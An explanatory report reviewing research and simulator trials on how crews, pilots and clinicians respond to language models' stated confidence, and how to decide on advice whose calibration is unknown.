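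The researchers compared these judgments with the models' token confidence. They had chosen questions from the whole range of token confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Token confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better than the others at judging GPT-3.5's answers, with an ECE of 0.29 in both groups.

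In a further experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while replies with no explanation gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones: the average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A medical officer may therefore put more trust in a diagnosis marked "90% sure" because a page of fluent reasoning comes with it.

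People gave the lowest probabilities after "I am not sure", higher ones after "I am somewhat sure", and the highest after "I am sure". The researchers then kept only the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's token confidence, to simulate a model whose wording reflects its internal confidence. In these responses, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved.

Participants' final answers to the exam questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the exam experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. An honest statement of uncertainty is useful to a space crew only if they can act on it, such as by repeating an ultrasound scan or waiting for advice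 from Earth.

### Reading "likely" and "pretty sure"

Phrases convey probability imprecisely. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, wrote in 1964 that he had asked colleagues what odds they meant by "a serious possibility" in a report they had all approved. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The United Nations' climate panel now defines its terms, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The word "likely" in a language model's answer has no such definition unless someone supplies one.

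*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated trivia task to measure how people respond to such phrases. Participants saw an answer introduced by a phrase and decided whether to rely on the answer.

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
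| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. With so few judgments, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, though the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is too large for that. The results measure decisions, so they do not show what probability each person had in mind. Two people who both read "pretty sure" as 70% might still disagree about whether 70% is enough.

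For a crew, disagreement between members matters as much as the average rate of reliance. If 52% of people rely on an answer introduced by "I'm pretty sure", two people chosen at random will make different decisions about half the time ($2 \times 0.52 \times 0.48 \approx 0.50$). If 96% rely on an answer, two people will differ only about 8% of the time. A well-calibrated model would need phrases of middling confidence for doubtful cases, and crew members are most likely to disagree about whether to rely on answers introduced by those phrases.

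Whether the model expresses doubt in the first person also seems to matter. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), an early experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) found that "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty had less effect. This helps only if the model expresses doubt when it is wrong, and the models that Omar and colleagues tested on medical exams were on average nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

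### Confidence and performance on similar cases

Stating confidence as a number instead of a phrase removes the ambiguity, but the number can still be miscalibrated. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) cites earlier studies suggesting that confidence scores help people decide when to rely on AI, as long as the scores are well calibrated. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues say in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that only limited research compares good and bad calibration.

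In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) included both kinds of confidence in one experiment. They asked 272 members of the public to predict whether 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, from details such as age, education and working hours. Four groups had help from an AI system, a conventional statistical model and not a language model, which was right on 32 of the 40. Everyone practised on ten people first and learned after every decision whether they had been right.

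| What participants saw | Average share of right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. Telling participants that the AI was right 80% of the time did not reliably help, presumably because the figure was the same for every case, so they could not use it to tell which predictions to doubt.

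The researchers gave four of the AI's eight errors low confidence and the other four high confidence. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw the confidence had 39% lower odds of following a low-confidence error, but 2.8 times the odds of following a high-confidence one. If people would have followed 80% of both kinds of error without seeing the confidence, these ratios imply that they would follow 71% of the low-confidence errors and 92% of the high-confidence ones when they saw it. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and showing the confidence helped mainly because people accepted more of the correct predictions.

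The balance would be worse in an emergency where the model stated high confidence in most of its wrong answers. This can probably happen with ultra-rare diseases, since one model in Jiang and colleagues' study was nearly always wrong but seems to have stated high confidence. People who relied on that model whenever its stated confidence was high would have followed nearly every wrong diagnosis.

In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), four of the same researchers and a physician draw recommendations for clinical software from the earlier experiment. They argue that showing people the AI's accuracy on similar past cases helped, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results only weakly support this. People who saw that accuracy also followed confident errors more often than people who saw only the prediction, with odds 1.9 times as high. The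 odds were 2.8 times as high for people who saw the confidence figure, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

The experiment also does not show which figure would help people catch more errors in practice, because Behzad and colleagues chose cases in which both figures were above the AI's overall accuracy of 80% or both were below it. It does show how people react to the two displays.

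In a rare emergency, there may be no similar cases on which to measure the AI's accuracy. The income data covered 196,665 people, and a decision tree sorted them into about 260 groups according to where the AI tended to make mistakes, so an average group contained hundreds of people. A spacecraft operator might have only three records of a particular fault, or none.

If the model had been right in all three cases, the screen would show "100% accurate on similar cases". Its true error rate could still be as high as 63%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Including less similar faults would bring back the problem of pooling different emergencies. A display that read "no similar cases" would at least be accurate, though Behzad and colleagues did not test how people would react to one.

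### What people check

Confidence can also affect whether people look for other evidence. Villavicencio and colleagues studied this with 192 people who had degrees but no medical jobs. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of written answers from GPT-4o mini, four of which were right. They could also follow links in the answers or search the web.

Equal numbers of participants saw each of four displays. One gave no information about uncertainty. Another showed a bar for the whole answer, based on a figure the model had stated. A third broke the answer into a diagram of claims and supporting arguments, each with its own figure. The last coloured individual words according to their token probabilities.

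| | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Each argument | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Final answer right | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Colouring the words made people agree with the model more often, and the paper reports no sign that they did so only when it was right. The display for the whole answer, the closest to "90% sure" on a crew's screen, slightly lowered people's confidence in their own answers but did not significantly change how often they agreed with the model.

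The diagram of arguments had the most worrying effect, because participants who saw it consulted other sources less often. They clicked on a link in 32% of cases, compared with 56% when no uncertainty was shown, and searched the web in 25%, compared with 34%. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised the key information. The researchers suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. If so, it didn't help them judge any better, since their accuracy was about the same as without it.

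People who saw one figure for the whole answer reported using a web search for 53% of the wrong answers and 38% of the right ones, which suggests that they focused some of their checking where it was needed. But people who saw no figures also reported searching more often for wrong answers (57%) than for right ones (48%), although that difference was not statistically significant.

People might still use a reliable confidence figure, despite the lack of improvement in this study. The researchers left the model's figures uncorrected, including high confidence in wrong answers, because current systems behave this way. The questions were also hard to settle by searching. One participant described checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right.

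### Physicians who follow wrong advice

Medical training does not reliably protect people from bad advice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately saw whether that patient recovered.

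The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
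| Drug works: effectiveness rating | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Drug useless: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Drug useless: effectiveness rating | 68 | 47 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and were still misled after seeing 60 outcomes, partly because their own treatment decisions affected which outcomes they saw. Based on the average treatment rates, when the drug worked, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, compared with 14 of the 30 others, only because more of them had received it. When the drug did not work, a typical physician saw about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after treatment and had only six or seven untreated ones for comparison.

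In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI unreliable followed its labels about as closely as those who trusted it. General distrust of AI may therefore do little to stop physicians from following a specific label they see.

These experiments were artificial. The physicians had no medical history or test results to compare with the label, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues think that participants probably assumed it had, and that physicians might have paid more attention to the outcomes if the system had been described as experimental. The AI also gave no confidence figure. But the physicians got far more feedback than a crew would. A medical officer treating a crewmate with suspected appendicitis has one patient, and may never learn whether the diagnosis was right.

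Physicians also make mistakes when bad advice comes from a familiar chatbot. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for one randomly chosen group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The training did not prevent this harm, and the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm because every physician had been trained.

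Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI advice. In a study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, medical students deferred to such advice more than experienced doctors did. The researchers attribute this to experts being able to check an argument against what they already know, while beginners treat the argument as part of the evidence. A crew medical officer who is not a physician would be closer to the students than to the experienced doctors.

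### Trials that show clinicians a model's confidence

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to see or not see a language model's stated confidence. The evidence on how clinicians would use it therefore comes from related studies.

Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital had ten readers interpret 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from either GPT-5, which was right 76% of the time, or GPT-4o, which was right 27% of the time, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. High model confidence was associated with better use of the suggestions (odds ratio 3.82). It is unclear from the news report whether the readers saw the model's confidence. If they didn't, the association could exist because confident suggestions were more often right, and right suggestions are easier to use well.

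The same study shows why a persuasive explanation can undermine a warning. Higher-quality explanations made readers less likely to reject right suggestions, but raised the odds of accepting wrong ones by 71%. In one case, the model mistook a solitary fibrous tumor for a synovial sarcoma and gave a persuasive explanation, and four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. Greater expertise cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 46%.

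Other trials varied the model's explanation. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes one in which some radiologists received a single diagnosis from GPT-4, some a step-by-step argument, and some a list of five diagnoses in order of likelihood. The ordered list is a weak form of stated confidence, since it ranks the diagnoses without showing how probable each one is. For example, a list headed by appendicitis looks the same whether the model gives appendicitis a probability of 90% or 30%.

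In a study reported by DHInsights, a health technology publication, clinicians' accuracy improved by 25.8% with an AI prediction alone and by 17.7% when a language model also explained the prediction. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. The explanations did bring physicians' confidence in their own decisions closer to their accuracy, so an explanation can improve a clinician's calibration without improving the diagnosis.

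*From Confidence to Checking* (Farahmandazad and Yoo, 2026) proposes a controlled experiment on how the design of diagnostic software affects how clinicians monitor and check its advice. A trial for emergency use would also need to include cases in which the model is confident and wrong, because a stated confidence that helps on ordinary cases could do the most harm in those cases.

### Clinicians' own confidence

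A medical officer who doubts the model has to rely on human judgment, which has a similar weakness. In a study published in *Radiology*, researchers at the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital asked 28 radiologists and 50 other clinicians, including orthopaedic specialists and paediatricians, to decide whether each of 48 bone X-rays showed a tumour or normal bone. Gueta (2026) reported the results in Hebrew in ynet's *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success*.

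On the hardest images, about 37% of the diagnoses were right, while average confidence stayed at about 80%. A coin toss would have been right half the time, so these images misled many people rather than just leaving them unsure. One of the lead researchers said the result reflects a limit of human decision-making, not a lack of professionalism.

The seven language models that did badly on Michael and colleagues' logic puzzles had almost the same accuracy and average confidence, but the tasks are too different to conclude much from this. A fair test of an onboard model would compare its calibration with that of the people who would otherwise make the decisions, on the same cases.

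The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a recent test in which a panel of radiologists outscored all 16 AI models on 200 imaging cases. Each answer included a confidence rating from 0 to 4, and "I don't know" was allowed. Confident right answers earned the most points, and confident errors were penalised. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model 758. The score combines accuracy with confidence, so the radiologists may have known more, judged their own knowledge better, or both.

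Human and machine overconfidence can also reinforce each other. Suppose a medical officer is 80% sure that a crewmate needs surgery and the model agrees with 90% confidence. If both figures were accurate, the two judgments were independent, and surgery had seemed as likely as not beforehand, the combined probability would be

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1} \approx 0.97$$

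On a hard case, both figures may be far too high, and both may be based on the same misleading scan. The officer would then feel almost certain because the two figures agreed, even though their agreement added very little evidence.

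## Simulator and mission trials with crews and emergency teams

Most experiments on how people use stated confidence put them at a desk, with time to think and nothing at stake. Trials in cockpits, flight simulators and mock medical cases come closer to a real emergency. They suggest that an AI assistant can help a crew avoid a fatal mistake but can also contribute to one. None of the teams that ran these trials has published a comparison of an assistant's stated confidence with its accuracy.

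### A medical assistant for astronauts

An astronaut on Mars could wait up to 44 minutes for a doctor on Earth to answer a question, according to ICT&health's *NASA and Google test AI-powered robot for space missions* (2026). At that delay, a doctor would need more than seven hours to take a patient's history by asking ten questions one at a time. Contact may also fail completely. *Doc-in-a Box* (Garcia, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale of crew independence that ends in a communications blackout, when the crew medical officer has to decide alone because mission control knows nothing about the case.

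NASA and Google built the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant for this situation. It takes the officer through the patient's history, a physical examination, the possible diagnoses and a plan of care. *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation* (Nelson, Al and colleagues, 2025) tested it in a format that medical schools use to examine students on mock patients. A volunteer played the medical officer, and three physicians scored the assistant's advice: a specialist in anaesthesia and pain medicine, a specialist in obstetrics and gynaecology, and an internist who was also an astronaut.

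The assistant scored 88% on an ankle injury, 80% on ear pain and 74% on flank pain. Flank pain is a typical symptom of a kidney stone, so the lowest score was on the case most like the medical officer's choice between appendicitis and a kidney stone. Each complaint had only one case, so the differences in score may be due to chance.

These percentages are scores on a marking scheme, so they don't show how many of the diagnoses were right. Nelson and colleagues report in their abstract that the assistant scored higher on diagnosis than on treatment, so it could have named the right cause of the flank pain and lost marks on the plan of care. If it had stated 90% confidence in its diagnosis, a score of 74% would not show whether that confidence was too high.

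The correlations between the three physicians' scores ranged from 0.74 to almost exactly 1, which Nelson and colleagues call strong agreement. But correlation shows only that the scores rose and fell together. If one physician always gave scores 15 points lower than another's, their scores would still have a correlation of 1.

The software has also been changing. Nelson and colleagues report using Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Garcia and colleagues, who worked on the same assistant, report moving from a 70-billion-parameter model to a 24-billion-parameter one that could run on a rugged portable computer. They give its accuracy as 77% to 88% compared with a physician, while the range in the three cases was 74% to 88%. They also report that modest-sized models answered without hallucinations (invented facts). A test on a few cases could easily miss occasional hallucinations.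 Any result for one model would also need checking again after a switch to another.

In May 2026 NASA still called the assistant a proof of concept. *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology to Mitigate Exploration Medical Risk* (Le, 2026) reports that the team had connected a handheld ultrasound probe and demonstrated real-time diagnosis during a simulated mission, but gives no accuracy figures. By June the assistant could run without a link to Earth. *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts* (Tarre, 2026) says that NASA was testing it on a ground-based twin of a computer on the International Space Station and had not put it into operational use. Red Hat, the software company that backs the tool for running the models, says that NASA's leaders will evaluate any further use after a demonstration.

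By November the collaboration had added a robot. If an astronaut had severe back pain that might mean kidney stones, the robot could fetch and prepare the ultrasound equipment, but ICT&health reports that a human medical officer would still interpret the images and choose the treatment. The officer would therefore have to judge how far to trust any diagnosis from the assistant. None of these accounts mentions the assistant stating how confident it is.

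### Pilots in recreated accidents

Arnold, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *A Pilot Study*, recreated the conditions of two fatal accidents in a flight simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They randomly assigned each of 23 pilots one of two AI assistants. The pilots had to fly a fully loaded Beech G36, a small single-engine aircraft, out of Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado. At the simulated temperature of 39°C, the thin air left the aircraft barely able to climb.

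One assistant was Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model, with access to aircraft manuals, flying videos and airport information. Pilots could question it by voice or text. The other, called LISA, monitored the flight and gave short warnings unprompted. It combined fixed rules with machine learning and drew on reports of past accidents and near-accidents. Before one take-off, for example, it warned a pilot about the runway and reminded them to set the flaps.

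On the first flight, the engine had lost some power. The only sign was an instrument reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. The pilot passed by abandoning the take-off. On the second flight, the engine worked normally, and the pilot had two attempts to climb high enough to clear the mountains.

| | Pilots with Claude | Pilots with LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned the first take-off | 0% | 80% |
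| Cleared the mountains on the second flight | 36% | 100% |

The Claude group had 11 pilots, so 36% is four pilots. The study does not give the size of the LISA group, but 80% would fit eight pilots out of ten. If the LISA group did have ten pilots and the choice of assistant made no difference, the chance of all eight first-flight passes falling in that group would be about 1 in 4,500. The difference would therefore be unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few pilots.

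The evidence that Claude caused crashes is weaker. Nine of the 11 pilots who used it stopped after the first flight. On the second flight, the other two asked it about the flaps, received wrong advice and crashed. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, and Claude applied the same rule to the G36, although the handbook called for flaps up in these conditions. Arnold and colleagues say the advice reassured a pilot who had rightly been in doubt.

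But seven of the 11 pilots in the group failed the second flight, and most of them had not asked Claude anything. Even if the advice had no effect, there would be a 38% chance that both pilots who used it would be among the seven. The study also had no group without an assistant, so it can't show whether having Claude was worse than having no assistant. Its best evidence of harm is that the two pilots followed advice that was wrong.

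If Claude had stated low confidence, those two pilots might have checked the 419-page handbook. The researchers don't mention asking Claude how confident it was, and its stated confidence might not have been low. Claude wrongly applied a rule that holds for most light aircraft, and nothing in such a question indicates that this aircraft is an exception. High stated confidence would have made the wrong advice more convincing.

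LISA drew on accident reports, and the researchers tested it only on recreations of past accidents. Its success therefore doesn't establish how well it would handle an emergency with no precedent.

### Assistants in airliners and a test aircraft

LeRAAT, an assistant from Stanford University, sends GPT-4o live data from a flight simulator, weather reports and relevant pages from the aircraft's manuals. In *LeRAAT*, Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) asked three professional pilots to fly two scenarios in a simulated Airbus A320neo. In the first, the fuel levels in the two wings became uneven on a flight from Miami to San Francisco. The assistant identified a possible leak and ranked the airports where the pilot could land. In the second, two hydraulic pumps failed on the final approach to Seattle in bad weather. The assistant advised landing anyway, because more systems might fail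 if the flight continued.

All three pilots valued the advice on where to divert and wanted to speak to the assistant instead of typing. Those who followed its instructions resolved the situation faster than those who didn't, but this compares one person with two. The researchers caution that resolving the situation faster is not necessarily a measure of success. Speed also doesn't show that the advice is right, since a pilot who follows bad advice without checking it will be quick too.

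Schlichting and colleagues list real-time confidence metrics among their ongoing work, but they do not say whether these would come from the model's own stated confidence or from some other measure. None of the other accounts of cockpit trials discussed here mentions a confidence display.

A related Stanford assistant has since been tested in a real aircraft, a Learjet 25. Beach's *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* describes flights by 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School. The assistant ran on an iPad and searched manuals and checklists for guidance. The pilots flew two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without, while the researchers measured their workload, decision-making and ability to diagnose confusing system failures.

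One member of the test team said the flights had helped him understand what information pilots trusted and what they asked next. A study of stated confidence would need to record something similar. FlightGlobal also reported that the team was still analysing the results in January 2026. There are no figures yet, and no results paper appears to have followed.

The European JARVIS project has run a similar comparison in a simulator. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article from the EU research information service CORDIS, describes a study with 21 commercial pilots at the German Aerospace Centre in September and October 2025. The assistant, from Collins Aerospace and Boeing, followed radio instructions during taxiing and take-off, supported decisions in cruise, and helped prepare for landing. Each pilot went through all three phases with and without it.

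The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their decisions about the rest of the flight, and asked about their trust in the system. They want to know how much such an assistant could help a pilot who is alone at the controls for part or all of a flight. They were still evaluating the data when the article appeared.

When every pilot flies both ways, differences in skill between groups can't bias the comparison. Practice could still make the second attempt easier, so the order has to vary from pilot to pilot.

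The JARVIS team also asked how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it sufficiently. A confidence display might well raise trust, but more trust helps only when the advice is right. In the experiment where people predicted strangers' incomes, participants who saw the AI's confidence followed its confident errors more often than those who didn't.

### Language models alone in a simulated cockpit

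A test without human pilots can cover many more emergencies. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had 12 language models operate the switches and levers of a simulated cockpit while an imaginary captain flew the aircraft. Its 73 tasks were based on 12 emergency procedures in the handbooks of two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. Every model attempted every task three times. An attempt succeeded only if the model achieved every goal without breaking a safety rule.

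The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its attempts, and the worst in 12.3%. The models had to recall the procedures without a checklist or emergency instructions, so an assistant with access to the handbook might do better. The table shows some of GPT-5.6 Sol's results.

| Emergency | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Cessna, engine fire in flight | 6 | 100% |
| Piper, engine failure in flight | 36 | 97% |
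| Piper, alternator failure | 15 | 93% |
| Cessna, engine restart in flight | 30 | 73% |
| Cessna, electrical fire in flight | 30 | 47% |
| Piper, engine fire in flight | 12 | 8% |

If GPT-5.6 Sol had stated 73% confidence after every attempt, its confidence would have matched its overall success rate almost exactly. But it would have been 65 points too high for an engine fire in the Piper and 27 points too low for one in the Cessna. The two fires might look like the same emergency to a passenger, but an operator that pooled their results to get a larger sample would learn little about either.

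The researchers did not ask the models to state their confidence, but the models' written reasoning contains examples of misplaced certainty. During an electrical fire in the Cessna, DeepSeek-V4-Pro decided to leave the standby battery on, which kept the fire burning. It then checked the warning panel five times, and each time the panel showed a fire. The model reasoned that the light might stay on until someone reset the system. It opened the cabin vents, restored the power and finished the task with the warning still lit. Qwen3.7-Max dismissed a live fire warning in a similar way.

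Repeating the task would have exposed some of the errors. In 31% of model-task pairs, the three attempts included both successes and failures. Models often left out a step they had completed in another attempt at the same task. A crew could spot a missing step by running the problem several times and comparing the proposed actions, which is the idea behind sampling agreement.

A check by a second model would be much less useful against errors that come from a mistaken belief. For an engine fire in the Piper, the handbook requires the pilot to open the cowl flap, which lets air out of the engine compartment. Three of the four models whose reasoning the researchers examined closed it on the burning side, often explaining that less air would starve the fire. This sounds sensible, so a second model might well agree. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not one of those four, succeeded in 40% of its attempts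 at procedures where several models had shared a mistaken reason, compared with 80% on a set of comparison tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all three attempts on 53% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard, its average success rate of 72.6% per attempt would have produced a share of about $0.726^3 \approx 38\%$, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. It would be very useful to a crew if the model stated lower confidence on those tasks. Researchers could test whether models do this by asking each one for its confidence at the end of every attempt.

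Trial designers would first have to decide whether the model's stated confidence refers to completing the whole procedure or only to achieving its critical goals, such as stopping a fire. A crew member who saw "95% sure" on a screen would need to know which it meant. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the whole procedure in 73% of its attempts but achieved the critical goals in at least 97%, because 54 of its 60 failed attempts achieved those goals and left something else undone. If it had stated 95% confidence throughout, it would have been badly overconfident about completing the procedure and slightly underconfident about achieving the critical goals.

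### Crises in the operating theatre

Anaesthetists use emergency manuals much as pilots use checklists. In a study published in March 2026, Hurley and colleagues wrote up each of seven crises from Stanford's manual as a short case and gave the cases to 22 language models. Cohen (2026) describes the method in *Summary of "Benchmarking Large Language Model Performance in Perioperative Crisis Responses"*. Each model had to respond as an anaesthetist would, by identifying the emergency, giving the urgent steps and preparing for what might happen next. Three of the researchers scored the answers and deducted points for harmful advice.

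The models did best on two forms of cardiac arrest, asystole and pulseless ventricular tachycardia. They did worse on fires in the patient's airway and on poisoning by local anaesthetic. In general, they scored higher on emergencies that also happen outside the operating theatre than on those specific to anaesthesia. The amount of published writing on each emergency may explain this difference, as it may for rare diseases.

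Models with extra medical training did worse than the larger models they came from. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, scored highest overall, so the rankings are now mainly of historical interest.

No clinical team used the advice, and the case descriptions supplied the facts that a real team would have to gather while treating the patient. Cohen does not describe any measure of the models' stated confidence. If the models stated as much confidence about an airway fire as about a cardiac arrest, their confidence would not warn a team that the advice on the fire was less reliable.

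### Why more pilots do not help to check calibration

| Trial | People using the system | Different problems | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's medical assistant | 1 volunteer | 3 cases | Not mentioned |
| Recreated accidents at MIT | 23 pilots | 2 flights | Not mentioned |
| LeRAAT | 3 pilots | 2 scenarios | Future work |
| Air Force Learjet | 24 pilots | 2 scenarios | Not mentioned |
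| JARVIS | 21 pilots | 3 flight phases | Not mentioned |
| Models alone in a cockpit | None | 73 tasks from 12 procedures | Not requested |
| Operating-theatre crises | None | 7 cases | Not mentioned |

A trial with 24 pilots can measure workload reasonably well because each pilot supplies a separate measurement. It can also show that an assistant is useful if the effect is as large as LISA's. One bad answer, such as the advice about the flaps, may be enough to reveal a gross error.

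The strength of the evidence about calibration depends on how many different problems the assistant has to solve. Both pilots who asked Claude about the flaps got the wrong answer, and a third probably would have too. Counting these as three independent errors would overstate the evidence about the model. NASA's assistant had only three cases. Even if it had stated 90% confidence in each and been right every time, a model that is right only half the time would also get all three right in one test out of eight.

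The simulated cockpit comes closest to having enough attempts to be useful, with 219 per model. But three attempts at the same task aren't independent, and some procedures had only two tasks. Researchers could check whether a model's confidence was roughly right across the whole set, and might detect a gap as large as the one for the Piper's engine fires, but they couldn't measure calibration precisely for any one emergency.

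Teams that run trials with crews could still record the model's stated confidence in each piece of advice without showing it to the pilots. This would add little to the cost of a Learjet flight. Several teams could combine their records if they used the same model and asked for its confidence in the same way.

All of this evidence comes from simulators, planned test flights and written cases. None of it describes a crew or medical team acting on a model's stated confidence in a real emergency. A useful report of such an event would have to include the confidence figure displayed, what the crew or team did, and the true cause of the emergency. Investigators can often work out the cause and the actions afterwards, but they would know the figure only if the software had saved it or someone remembered it.

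## Deciding on advice when its calibration is unknown

A crew that sees "95% sure" on a screen still has to decide whether to act, even with no record of the model's accuracy in that kind of emergency. How much the missing record matters depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

Let $p$ be the chance that the advice is right. Compared with not acting, following right advice gains the crew $B$ and following wrong advice costs it $C$. On average, acting gains $pB - (1-p)C$, which is above zero when

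$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Suppose a medical officer is considering an operation for appendicitis, and an unnecessary operation would do nine times as much harm as a necessary one would do good. Then $C = 9B$, and the officer should operate only if the diagnosis has more than a 90% chance of being right.

"Not acting" here means whatever the crew would otherwise do, such as waiting or giving painkillers. If waiting is dangerous, acting on correct advice has a larger benefit, so the threshold is lower. For a patient who would probably die without surgery, $B$ might be as large as $C$, which would put the threshold at 50%.

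### When the true figure could be anywhere from 70% to 97%

Suppose the model's stated confidence is 95%, but its true accuracy at that level could be anywhere from 70% to 97%. The table shows the average result of acting, in units of $B$, depending on how much harm a mistake does.

| Cost of a wrong action | Threshold | If truly 70% | If truly 95% | If truly 97% | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
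| 1 × B | 50% | +0.40 | +0.90 | +0.94 | Yes |
| 2 × B | 67% | +0.10 | +0.85 | +0.91 | Yes |
| 5 × B | 83% | −0.80 | +0.70 | +0.82 | Depends |
| 9 × B | 90% | −2.00 | +0.50 | +0.70 | Depends |
| 20 × B | 95% | −5.30 | −0.05 | +0.37 | Depends |
| 40 × B | 98% | −11.30 | −1.05 | −0.23 | No |

If the threshold for acting lies outside the range of 0.70 to 0.97, the decision is the same throughout that range. The crew should act if the harm from a mistake is less than about 2.3 times the gain (0.70/0.30), and should not act if it is more than about 32 times the gain (0.97/0.03). The crew needs to know more about the model's calibration only if the ratio of harm to gain is between these two values.

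At nine to one, an officer who trusts the stated 95% expects to gain half of $B$ by operating, but if the true figure is 70%, operating loses $2B$ on average. If every figure from 70% to 97% seems equally likely, the officer can use their average, because the expected result of operating is linear in $p$. That average is 83.5%, below the 90% needed to break even, so the officer should not operate.

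An officer may have no good reason to treat all those figures as equally likely. A more cautious rule is to judge each option by its worst case, which rules out acting whenever the threshold is above 70%. The two rules give different answers when a mistake costs five times the gain, which puts the threshold at 83.3%. Treating the figures as equally likely gives 83.5%, just enough to justify acting, but the worst case is an expected loss of $0.8B$.

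The crew also has to guess the range, and a guess based on results from ordinary cases could be much too narrow. One open-weight model's accuracy on ultra-rare diseases was 4.3%. If the bottom of the range were that low, the crew could be sure that acting was right only if the harm from a mistake were less than about a twentieth of the benefit from a success.

### The case for using the number anyway

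A crew that ignores the model's stated confidence still has to choose, and waiting can be the worst option. People who won't act without a checked number are in effect setting $p$ to zero, which is also an unchecked estimate. If an engine is on fire, zero could be a far worse estimate than the model's.

The crew's own judgment may be no better calibrated, as the clinicians' overconfidence in the Israeli X-ray study suggests. If so, poor calibration is not a reason to prefer the crew's judgment to the model's advice.

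But both arguments are reasons to use the model's advice, and neither shows that its stated confidence adds anything. An officer can check for acute appendicitis because the model suggested it, and still ignore the model's claim to be "90% sure". The comparison with human judgment is also incomplete, because crew members have trained together and may know who tends to be overconfident about what. They have no such experience of the model in an emergency that none of them has faced before.

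A third argument does concern the stated confidence. A low figure may be a useful warning even if a high one doesn't justify acting on the advice.

### Low numbers and abstention

This asymmetry can hold even if the model is badly calibrated. Imagine that a model is right in 70% of cases, and that it states less than 50% confidence in 30% of its wrong answers but only 5% of its right ones. After a low figure, the chance that the answer is right is

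$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.05}{0.70 \times 0.05 + 0.30 \times 0.30} = 28\%$$

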